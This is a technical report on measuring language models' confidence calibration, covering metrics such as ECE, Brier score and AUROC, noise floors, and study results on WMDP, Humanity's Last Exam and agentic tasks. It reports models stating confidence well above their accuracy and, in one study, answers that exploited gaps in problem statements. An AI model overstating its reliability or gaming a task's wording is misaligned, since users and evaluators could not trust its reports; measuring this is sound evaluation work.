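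Rewording the request for confidence changed the stated confidence more than rewording the original question's instructions did. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the request, which varied the scale, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases. Stated confidence for the same question typically varied by 8.7 points across these versions, compared with 1.4 points when the question's instructions were reworded.

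In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) turned each possible answer into a full statement and compared the statements' token probabilities. With one wording, the models were overconfident. Kissling and colleagues then averaged the confidence in the chosen answer over five wordings, counting it as zero for any wording where another answer scored higher. For Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the calibration error from 11 points to 3. The method needs no repeated sampling, so it could work in a single-sample evaluation if the test supplies answer options and the evaluator has access to token probabilities.

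Kissling and colleagues also found that calibration depends on the number of answer options, and that adding "possibly" to a statement often reduces overconfidence. A model's calibration may therefore differ between a four-option test and a 20-option test on the same subject.

It is therefore risky to compare confidence figures from different developers' reports. Suppose one model averages 85% when asked for a percentage about its own answer, and another averages 75% when asked to judge an answer in the user's message. That ten-point gap is smaller than the average change Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in the same models when they moved the answer between the model's own turn and the user's message. A fair comparison would use the same questions, answer options and confidence prompt for both models. An evaluator could then repeat it with several versions of the confidence prompt to see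 whether the ranking depends on the wording, without sampling new answers to the test questions.

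## How is calibration measured from single right-or-wrong outcomes?

One answer can't show whether a confidence of 70% was well chosen, as Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) point out in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*. An evaluator has to collect many answers with about the same confidence and count how many are right.

Measuring calibration by grouping answers by the model's confidence works only if the answer key is correct and the outcomes are roughly independent, which they may not be for questions about the same experiment. The evaluator also has to treat the answers in a group as alike, although they may have only their confidence level in common.

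Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in each of 100 virology answers and 100 chemistry answers, and gets 65 right in virology and 95 in chemistry. It looks perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time overall, but it is overconfident in virology and underconfident in chemistry. Manggala and colleagues give an example with the same percentages, and propose that a model should count as calibrated only if it is calibrated within each group of similar questions. They form the groups automatically from the text of the questions and answers. Writers of hazardous-knowledge tests usually sort their questions by subject already, so an evaluator can use those subjects as the groups.

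*Beyond calibration* (2022) studies this hidden error, which it calls grouping loss, in image and language models. Even after recalibration, the models were too confident on some kinds of input and not confident enough on others. Checking calibration separately for more subjects reveals more of this error but leaves fewer questions in each group.

### Five measures on one quiz

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about birds and uses only three confidence levels.

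| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A **reliability diagram** plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 50% group lies above the diagonal because the model was underconfident, and the other two lie below it. Weather forecasters have long used the idea, which *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces to a 1920 table showing how often it rained for each range of forecast probability, such as 10–20%.

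The diagram shows where the errors are, but its shape can depend on how the evaluator forms the groups. The groups are obvious in the bird quiz, but if a model gives figures like 63% and 71.5%, the evaluator has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 groups, and the three diagrams are very different.

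The **calibration gap** is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. Here it is 76% minus 70%, or 6 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence. Calculating it requires no groups, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so the gap would be zero in the virology and chemistry example.

The **expected calibration error (ECE)** takes the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its direction, and averages the results, weighted by the number of answers. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, average confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

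$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|a_k - c_k| .$$

Each group in the bird quiz is 10 points off, so the ECE is 10 points. This is larger than the calibration gap because, in the ECE, the underconfident group doesn't offset the two overconfident ones.

A model with no discrimination can get a perfect ECE. For example, it could report 70% confidence in every answer, right or wrong, and be right 70% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) both warn about this.

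A small change in the number of groups can also change ECE greatly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a case where ECE is either zero or nearly 50 percentage points, depending on whether the number of groups is odd or even. For example, suppose a model assigns 50.1% confidence to 50 right answers and 49.9% to 50 wrong ones. With eleven groups of equal width, all the answers fall in the middle group, where average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so ECE is zero. With ten groups, a boundary at 50% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and ECE is 49.9 points.

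The **Brier score**, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, needs no groups. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A model gets the best expected score by giving its true chance of being right, so it can't gain by exaggerating or by hedging. The bird quiz has a Brier score of 0.21. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts, where $a$ is the overall accuracy:

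$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

For the bird quiz, this gives $0.01 - 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.21$. The model's confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but its miscalibration cancels the benefit. Saying "70% sure" every time would have given the same score.

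The Brier score depends partly on the base rate of correct answers, which makes scores hard to compare between tests. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. A model that gets half the questions right and reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, which is worse, although it answers more questions correctly and is just as well calibrated. Models with equal Brier scores may also differ in calibration. On a 200-question test in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two models both scored 0.103, but one had nearly twice the calibration error of the other, as measured by a smoothed version of ECE.

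**AUROC** measures discrimination by comparing the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one, counting ties as half. The bird quiz has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 944 of them and the two tie in 712, so the AUROC is (944 + 712/2)/2,100, or about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that this makes it suitable for token scores, which may not be probabilities. But a model could halve every figure without changing its AUROC. Mixing easy and hard questions can also inflate AUROC. If half the questions are from primary school and half from a doctoral exam, a model can get a high AUROC just by being surer of the school questions, even if it cannot tell its right doctoral answers from its wrong ones.

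### How much error would a perfectly calibrated model show?

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 30 answers at 75% confidence, its accuracy on them will typically miss 75% by about six points through chance alone. Accuracy will be too high in some groups of answers and too low in others, but ECE ignores direction, so the misses add up instead of cancelling.

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper about fitting simulators to data, gives a formula for the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show on average:

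$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sum_k \sqrt{n_k\,c_k(1-c_k)} .$$

On a test of 300 questions in ten equal groups, with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8 points. An ECE of 6 points on such a test is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

| Questions | Groups | Average ECE under perfect calibration |
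|---:|---:|---:|
| 96 | 10 | about 10 points |
| 300 | 5 | 4.2 points |
| 300 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 20 | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 points |

This noise floor makes it risky to compare ECE figures from tests of different sizes. A perfectly calibrated model on a test as short as the 96-question World-Class Biology could easily get a higher measured ECE than a model with a true calibration error of eight points on a 1,000-question test.

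The floor also depends on the confidence figures. Outcomes vary less when the chance of success is close to 0 or 1, so the floor is lower for a model that is nearly always very confident. If half of 300 answers had a confidence of about 85% and the other half about 95%, the floor would be only 1.9 points. An evaluator should therefore calculate the floor from the model's own confidence figures.

In one of the simulator paper's examples, with 1,000 test cases, increasing the number of groups from 5 to 50 raised the measured ECE from 2.5 to 5.9 points. Nearly all of this apparent deterioration was noise, because the floor also rose, from 1.9 to 5.6 points.

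Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that the upward bias in ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models. If a group's true gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points, chance will push the measured gap above 20 about as often as below it, so the errors largely cancel. If the true gap is zero, chance can only increase its measured size. The bias can also lead to bad decisions. When Roelofs and colleagues chose among three ways of recalibrating each of ten image classifiers, they picked the best one only three times using ECE and seven times using a less biased measure.

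### Separating miscalibration from chance

The most direct check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes a procedure called consistency resampling. In its simplest form, the evaluator keeps the model's confidence figures but replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, so that an answer at 70% has a 70% chance of counting as right. After several thousand repetitions, the evaluator knows the range of ECE values that chance alone would produce. (The full procedure also redraws the confidence figures from the model's own, to allow for chance in which questions came up.)

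For the bird quiz, the simulated ECE averages 5.4 points and reaches the observed 10 points about 6% of the time. So although every group is ten points off, the evidence that the model is miscalibrated is weaker than it looks. The same simulation can also produce a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram, as Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend, so readers can see which points are farther from the diagonal than chance would explain.

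Failing to detect miscalibration doesn't prove that the model is well calibrated. With few questions, even a badly calibrated model may fall inside the simulated range.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result would vary if the test used other questions of the same kind. The evaluator draws 300 questions at random from the 300 on the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. Doing this thousands of times gives an interval. If questions come in related sets, the evaluator should draw whole sets. To compare two confidence methods on the same answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses a paired bootstrap, which recalculates the difference between the methods on each draw. Bootstrap intervals work well for the calibration gap and the Brier score, but they tend to be too high for ECE, because noise already inflates ECE and each redrawn test adds more.

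Using fewer groups lowers the floor but allows more errors to cancel. With a single group, ECE equals the size of the calibration gap. The floor for 300 questions would fall to 1.9 points, but the measured error on the bird quiz would be 6 points instead of 10.

Researchers disagree about where to put the boundaries. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when groups held equal numbers of answers than when they covered equal ranges of confidence, but the simulator paper found that equal numbers gave a higher noise floor on its own problems. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the boundaries, merging neighbouring groups until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Their method would merge the 50% and 70% groups in the bird quiz, since both were right 60% of the time.

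Smoothed ECE does not use groups. In the version by Błasiok and Nakkiran, each answer's error (its outcome minus its confidence) counts most at its own confidence level and less at levels farther away. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they are at nearby confidence levels, and the measure is the average size of what remains. A wider smoothing range never increases the result, so exactly one width equals the resulting error. Błasiok and Nakkiran use that width, so the evaluator has no setting to choose. In their illustration, ordinary ECE with 15 groups is 16.1 points and the smoothed version is 13.8, give or take 1.6.

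Smoothing prevents jumps at group boundaries, but even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on a finite test, so the simulation is still worth running. Evaluators should also report which version they used. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure with almost the same name uses a fixed width.

Other methods try to remove the bias. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) estimates the bias and subtracts it from the measured ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction to the confidence figures from one part of the data, then measures how much that correction helps on the rest. A correction that only fits noise won't help on new data, so it can't inflate the estimate.

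### Forecasts that require no insight

A calibration score is easier to interpret next to the score of a simple rule that knows nothing about individual questions. Three such rules are useful:

- **Always say 50%.** The Brier score is 0.25 whatever the accuracy.
- **Always give the base rate**, meaning the model's overall accuracy $a$. The Brier score is $a(1-a)$ and the ECE is zero. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows the exact accuracy beforehand. An evaluator can use the accuracy on an earlier, similar test instead.
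- **Pick a random number from 0 to 1.** The Brier score averages 0.333 whatever the accuracy.

All three have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses random confidence to examine an apparent improvement in calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, o3 had a calibration error of 34 points, against 83 for the older o1. (This is a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root.) But attaching random confidence to o3's answers gave an error of 36, so the model's own figures were hardly better than random ones. Most models do badly on this exam, so a model can reduce its error there just by stating lower confidence on everything.

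Their results on easy arithmetic problems support this explanation. o3 got 97% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24 points. The smaller o4-mini, which had done much worse than o3 on the hard exam, had an error of 3 points. An evaluator who used only one test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the other.

### Eighty-seven open conjectures

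In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested confidence on questions without an answer key. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to solve them over about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and five with faulty or unclear statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and a computer checked the proofs.

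| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Solved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average confidence was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%. The model was overconfident in every group, so the groups' errors didn't cancel out, and the ECE and the calibration gap were both about 51 points. Noise can't explain an error this large, because the model's confidence levels implied about 54 solutions.

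| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's confidence | 0.351 | 0.714 |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always the base rate (10.3%) | 0.093 | 0.5 |

The model's Brier score of 0.351 is slightly worse than random numbers would get on average. Miscalibration contributes about 0.267 and the base rate 0.093, while discrimination subtracts only 0.010. (These add up to 0.350 because confidence varied a little within each group.) The comparison with random numbers is somewhat harsh, though, because the list included only problems where the model's confidence was 50% or above. The best possible score on that list was about 0.22, which would have required 100% confidence on the nine problems the model solved and 50% on the rest.

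The ranking of the confidence figures looks more useful than their exact values. The AUROC of 0.714 means that a solved problem had higher confidence than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems where its confidence was at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done better with those than with a random selection.

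The evidence for this ranking ability is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because it rests on nine successes. If confidence were unrelated to success, four or more of the nine would fall among those 17 problems about 7% of the time. Five of the successes also came from two families of related problems, so they were not independent. Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems together in a slightly larger set of 92 and got a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

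Scoring even a few answers differently can also change the result. Two of the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the problem statements. In the set of 92, the AUROC is 0.660 if these count as solutions and 0.718 if they count as failures. The study also didn't fix the amount of effort per problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ranking look good.

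### Thirty-two attempts per task

Each conjecture has only one recorded outcome, so nobody can tell whether the failure on the 90% problem reflects a bad forecast or bad luck. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used repeated attempts, which can distinguish the two. It gave three open models practical computing tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing code, and let each model attempt each task 32 times from a fresh start. Before making any attempts, each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the study used the average.

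| Task | Model | Predicted success | Successes in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| mlflow-register | Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 1 |
| mlflow-register | GLM-5.2 | 96% | 29 |
| token-auth-websocket | Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 0 |
| token-auth-websocket | GLM-5.2 | 88% | 26 |

On the second task, both models predicted success with 88% confidence. GLM-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time, so its prediction was about right, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded. If each model had made only one attempt, GLM-5.2 would have had about a one-in-five chance of failing, and a failure would have made its record identical to Qwen3.5-9B's.

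Repeated attempts also let us separate the two things the Brier score combines, forecast error and sampling noise. GLM-5.2 has a Brier score of 0.157 on the second task, but a perfect forecast of its success probability would still have scored 0.152 because of noise. The difference is no larger than the error in estimating that probability from 32 attempts. Qwen3.5-9B's score of 0.774 comes entirely from its bad forecast.

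A single attempt per task would have been enough to estimate average overconfidence, although with a wider margin of error. On a set of 100 tasks, predictions exceeded success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for the small model Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. But single attempts can't show which tasks a model misjudges, or whether it is well calibrated only because its errors cancel. If a model solves 60% of the tasks it gave a 60% chance of solving, it might have a 60% chance on each, or it might always solve some and never solve the others. A second attempt per task would be enough to distinguish these cases.

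Even 32 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to about 9%. Averaging five predictions removes some of their random variation, so a single prediction would be somewhat less accurate. Extra attempts don't add tasks, so Suvarna and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks rather than attempts.

### A procedure for a single-sample test

An evaluator with 300 questions and one answer to each could proceed as follows:

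1. **Fix the rules before the run.** Write down the confidence prompt, the measures, the way of forming groups and the treatment of refusals. On a four-option test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would flatter a model that refuses the hardest questions. On a hazardous-knowledge test, it is better to report the refusal rate separately and show the results both ways.
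2. **Record more than the score.** For every question, save the answer, the confidence, the outcome, the subject, and any passage or experiment that it shares with other questions.
3. **Start with the calibration gap.** Report it with a bootstrap interval, both overall and for each subject. This is the most reliable of the measures when there are few questions.
4. **Draw a reliability diagram with about five groups.** Print the number of answers in each. Keep answers with the same confidence together, even if this makes the groups unequal.
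5. **Compare the ECE with simulated perfect calibration.** Report the observed value, the simulated average and the value that only 5% of simulations exceed. If the observed value is below that limit, say that the test did not detect miscalibration, and avoid calling the model well calibrated.
6. **Give the Brier score with its three parts**, next to the scores for always saying 50%, always giving the base rate and choosing at random.
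7. **Give AUROC with an interval**, and state how many right and wrong answers it rests on. Calculate it within each subject too, to check that the model is doing more than telling easy subjects from hard ones.
8. **Draw a second answer to a random subset of the questions**, if the budget allows. The disagreements between the two outcomes give an estimate of the sampling noise, which sets a lower limit on the Brier score of any forecast made before the model answers.

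## Are current models well calibrated on expert-level questions?

Very little published research measures calibration on hazardous-knowledge tests. Reports on these tests tend to focus on accuracy. Meta, for example, reports that Code World Model scored 78.1% ± 2.3 points on the biology part of WMDP.

One study from September 2026 measured calibration on WMDP, but it tested a specialised model that cannot write text. The rest of the evidence is indirect because it comes from other difficult questions. Recent models are overconfident on most of those, by amounts that vary greatly with the model and the task.

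### An audit on WMDP

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested JEV on 6,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP and LAB-Bench. JEV is a commercial model that reads a question with its answer options and returns a probability for each option in a single step. The paper treated the highest probability as JEV's confidence.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | Wrong when at least 90% sure |
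|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 85.2% | 3.6 | 0.855 | 3.9% |
| WMDP biology, paraphrased | 811 | 80.1% | 4.4 | 0.823 | 6.3% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 73.0% | 5.7 | 0.824 | 5.6% |
| WMDP computer security | 1,987 | 63.4% | 3.3 | 0.774 | 7.5% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 108 | 53.7% | 12.4 | 0.620 | 7.7% |
| LAB-Bench LitQA2 | 199 | 40.2% | 16.8 | 0.656 | 38.1% |

JEV is well calibrated on WMDP. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of perhaps two points by chance on the larger parts of the test. JEV's confidence also helps identify its errors. Excluding the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 85% to 97% in biology and from 63% to 79% in computer security.

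The LAB-Bench results are worse, although the small number of questions exaggerates the difference. Most of the 12 points on ProtocolQA could be noise, but the error on LitQA2, which tests knowledge of the research literature, is too large to be mostly noise. The 38.1% in the last column is only eight wrong answers out of 21, but it shows that a confidence threshold chosen on WMDP may fail on another biology test.

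JEV's answers to individual questions varied more than its overall accuracy. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave JEV each WMDP biology and computer-security question four times with the same prompt, then four times with the options in different orders. In computer security, the answer changed on 9.2% of questions when the prompt stayed the same and on 37.4% when the order varied, yet overall accuracy differed by less than a point between orders. An evaluator who only repeated the original prompt would have missed most of this instability. Low confidence was a partial sign of it. When JEV was less than 50% sure, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, though that option was right only 21.8% of the time. It showed no such preference when it was at least 90% sure.

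These results may not apply to a chatbot that reasons at length and then states a percentage. JEV reports option probabilities directly, much like the models that Kadavath and colleagues found to be well calibrated in 2022. The wording of the answer options may also have helped JEV. No comparable results appear to have been published for SecureBio's harder tests.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of models' stated confidence on expert questions comes from Humanity's Last Exam. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, nearly 1,000 specialists helped write the exam's 2,500 questions. About 11% concern biology or medicine and 7% chemistry. The rules prohibit content related to weapons of mass destruction, so the exam is similar in difficulty to a hazardous-knowledge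 test but does not cover the same material.

The table below uses the version of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. The last column gives the error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, which equals the percentage of questions it got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Error if always 100% sure |
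|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

(The last three rows are Scale AI's figures, as the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduced them in May 2026.)

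Calibration errors have fallen substantially since GPT-4o, but much of the drop comes from models answering more questions correctly. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the error fell from 72 points to 51. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have gone from 78 to 54, so Gemini's confidence was hardly more informative than before. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro did better, but both had about two-thirds of the error that constant certainty would have produced.

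In late November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The next two entries had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, but models with almost the same accuracy can still differ widely in overconfidence.

In April 2025, o3's confidence scores were about as well calibrated as random numbers, and Han and colleagues found that three other OpenAI models did much worse. For example, o4-mini had a calibration error of 57 points, while random confidence would have given it 39. For a model that is right about half the time, random confidence would give an error of a little under 30 points. On the November leaderboard, the second entry has a lower error than that, but the first and third do not.

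The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary set of hard questions. Its makers tested each proposed question on several leading models and generally kept only those the models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If only the 200 it got wrong are kept, the model will show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on them. This effect should be strongest for the models used to screen the questions and weaker for later models, which may share only some of their mistakes.

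Errors in the answer key can also make models look overconfident. An earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. It adds that the exam's makers partly replicated this finding. If 30% of a key is wrong, a model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time might get credit for only 42% of its answers, so it would look overconfident by 18 percentage points in those subjects. Biology and chemistry make up less than a fifth of the exam, so these errors change the overall figures by at most about five points. The makers now maintain a corrected version of the exam called HLE-Rolling, last updated in September 2026.

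### Fifteen models and one person

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, has no such filter. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions fall into four equal groups: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of specific words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. These are not expert subjects, but a sensible answerer should admit to guessing on some of the questions. Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving their confidence as a percentage each time.

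A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows results for the volunteer and nine of the models. The fourth column gives the Brier score each would have got by stating their own overall accuracy as their confidence on every question.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating the base rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
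| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 8.6 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 12.4 |
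| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34.4 |

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for calibrated random guessing. Because Brier scores depend on the base rate, comparing each model with its own base rate is fairer. Only three models failed to beat that baseline: Gemini 2.5 Pro very narrowly, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by a wide margin.

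The human tester did about as well as the two best models, whose Brier scores were lower by only 0.002, far less than the variation between runs. The tester's score was also roughly half the base-rate score, a larger improvement than any model achieved. However, this result comes from one person on one occasion, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the tester's accuracies in the four groups average 66%, not 70.5%.

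On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. This counts as underconfidence, though it may also mean that the answer options contained clues to the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's errors came mostly from the spatial and word-recall questions, on which it was severely overconfident.

### Answers from a folder of documents

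In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested professional work more directly. Six models acted as financial analysts and answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents they needed, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. When the folder held only the relevant documents, its answers in the same band had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. With the full folder, average confidence was 93.5%, and 88.9% were right.

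| Model and folder | Average confidence, all answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 18.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 |

Claude Fable 5's confidence also separated good answers from doubtful ones to some extent. Answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right only 65% of the time in each condition, so they were less reliable than the rest and much less reliable than its confidence implied.

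On an easier test in the same study, which involved reading charts, both models got 97.1% right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was again 98%, this time within one point of its accuracy. Claude Fable 5 averaged 89%, so it was underconfident by eight points. Neither model adjusted its average confidence properly between the two tests, and part of Claude Fable 5's advantage on the financial questions arose because its usual level of confidence happened to suit them.

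The size of the gaps is uncertain because the automatic grader made mistakes. It rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the 12 combinations of model and folder, an average of about three percentage points per combination. Sánchez also found two of the questions defective. Under a provisional rescoring of all the models, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 72% to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence would probably remain under a fairer grader, since even treating the three attempts at each question as one gives a margin of about 12 points, but the true gap may be well below 16 points.

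### Confidence before an attempt

Models are also too optimistic about work they have not started, as in the study where one solved far fewer conjectures than it predicted. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

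A second experiment tested whether feedback helps. Each model received nine offers of work in turn, earning $1 for each task it solved and losing $1 for each it attempted and failed. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the offers and earned more. However, its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

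In a third experiment, the models worked on 500 longer software tasks and updated their predictions after each step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the predictions to improve as the models learned more about each task. The reasoning models predicted success no better than the others. Only this experiment tested reasoning models, because in the first two they could have solved the task before making a prediction.

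### Do newer models and longer reasoning help?

Studies disagree about whether newer models and longer reasoning improve calibration, partly because of differences in accuracy. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 on five sets of questions. For three of the models, calibration error rose almost exactly as accuracy fell, as it would if they stated about the same high confidence on every set. The link was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

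Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 11 models. The models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but their overconfidence was on hard tests, and they were underconfident on easy ones. People show this "hard-easy effect" too. If the effect also holds for hazardous knowledge, a model will be more overconfident on SecureBio's difficult tests than on WMDP.

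The LifeEval test shows that accuracy is only part of the explanation. Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and current minimum age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability, so the result does not depend on single right-or-wrong outcomes. On average, models were overconfident for the one-year range, with 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%, and underconfident for the 20-year range, with 80.5% against 92.0%.

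Reasoning models and ordinary chat models guessed about equally well on LifeEval, with success probabilities of 54% and 53%. But the reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the chat models. The difference also appears within single companies. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an ECE of 3.1 points, compared with 12.4 for its chat model.

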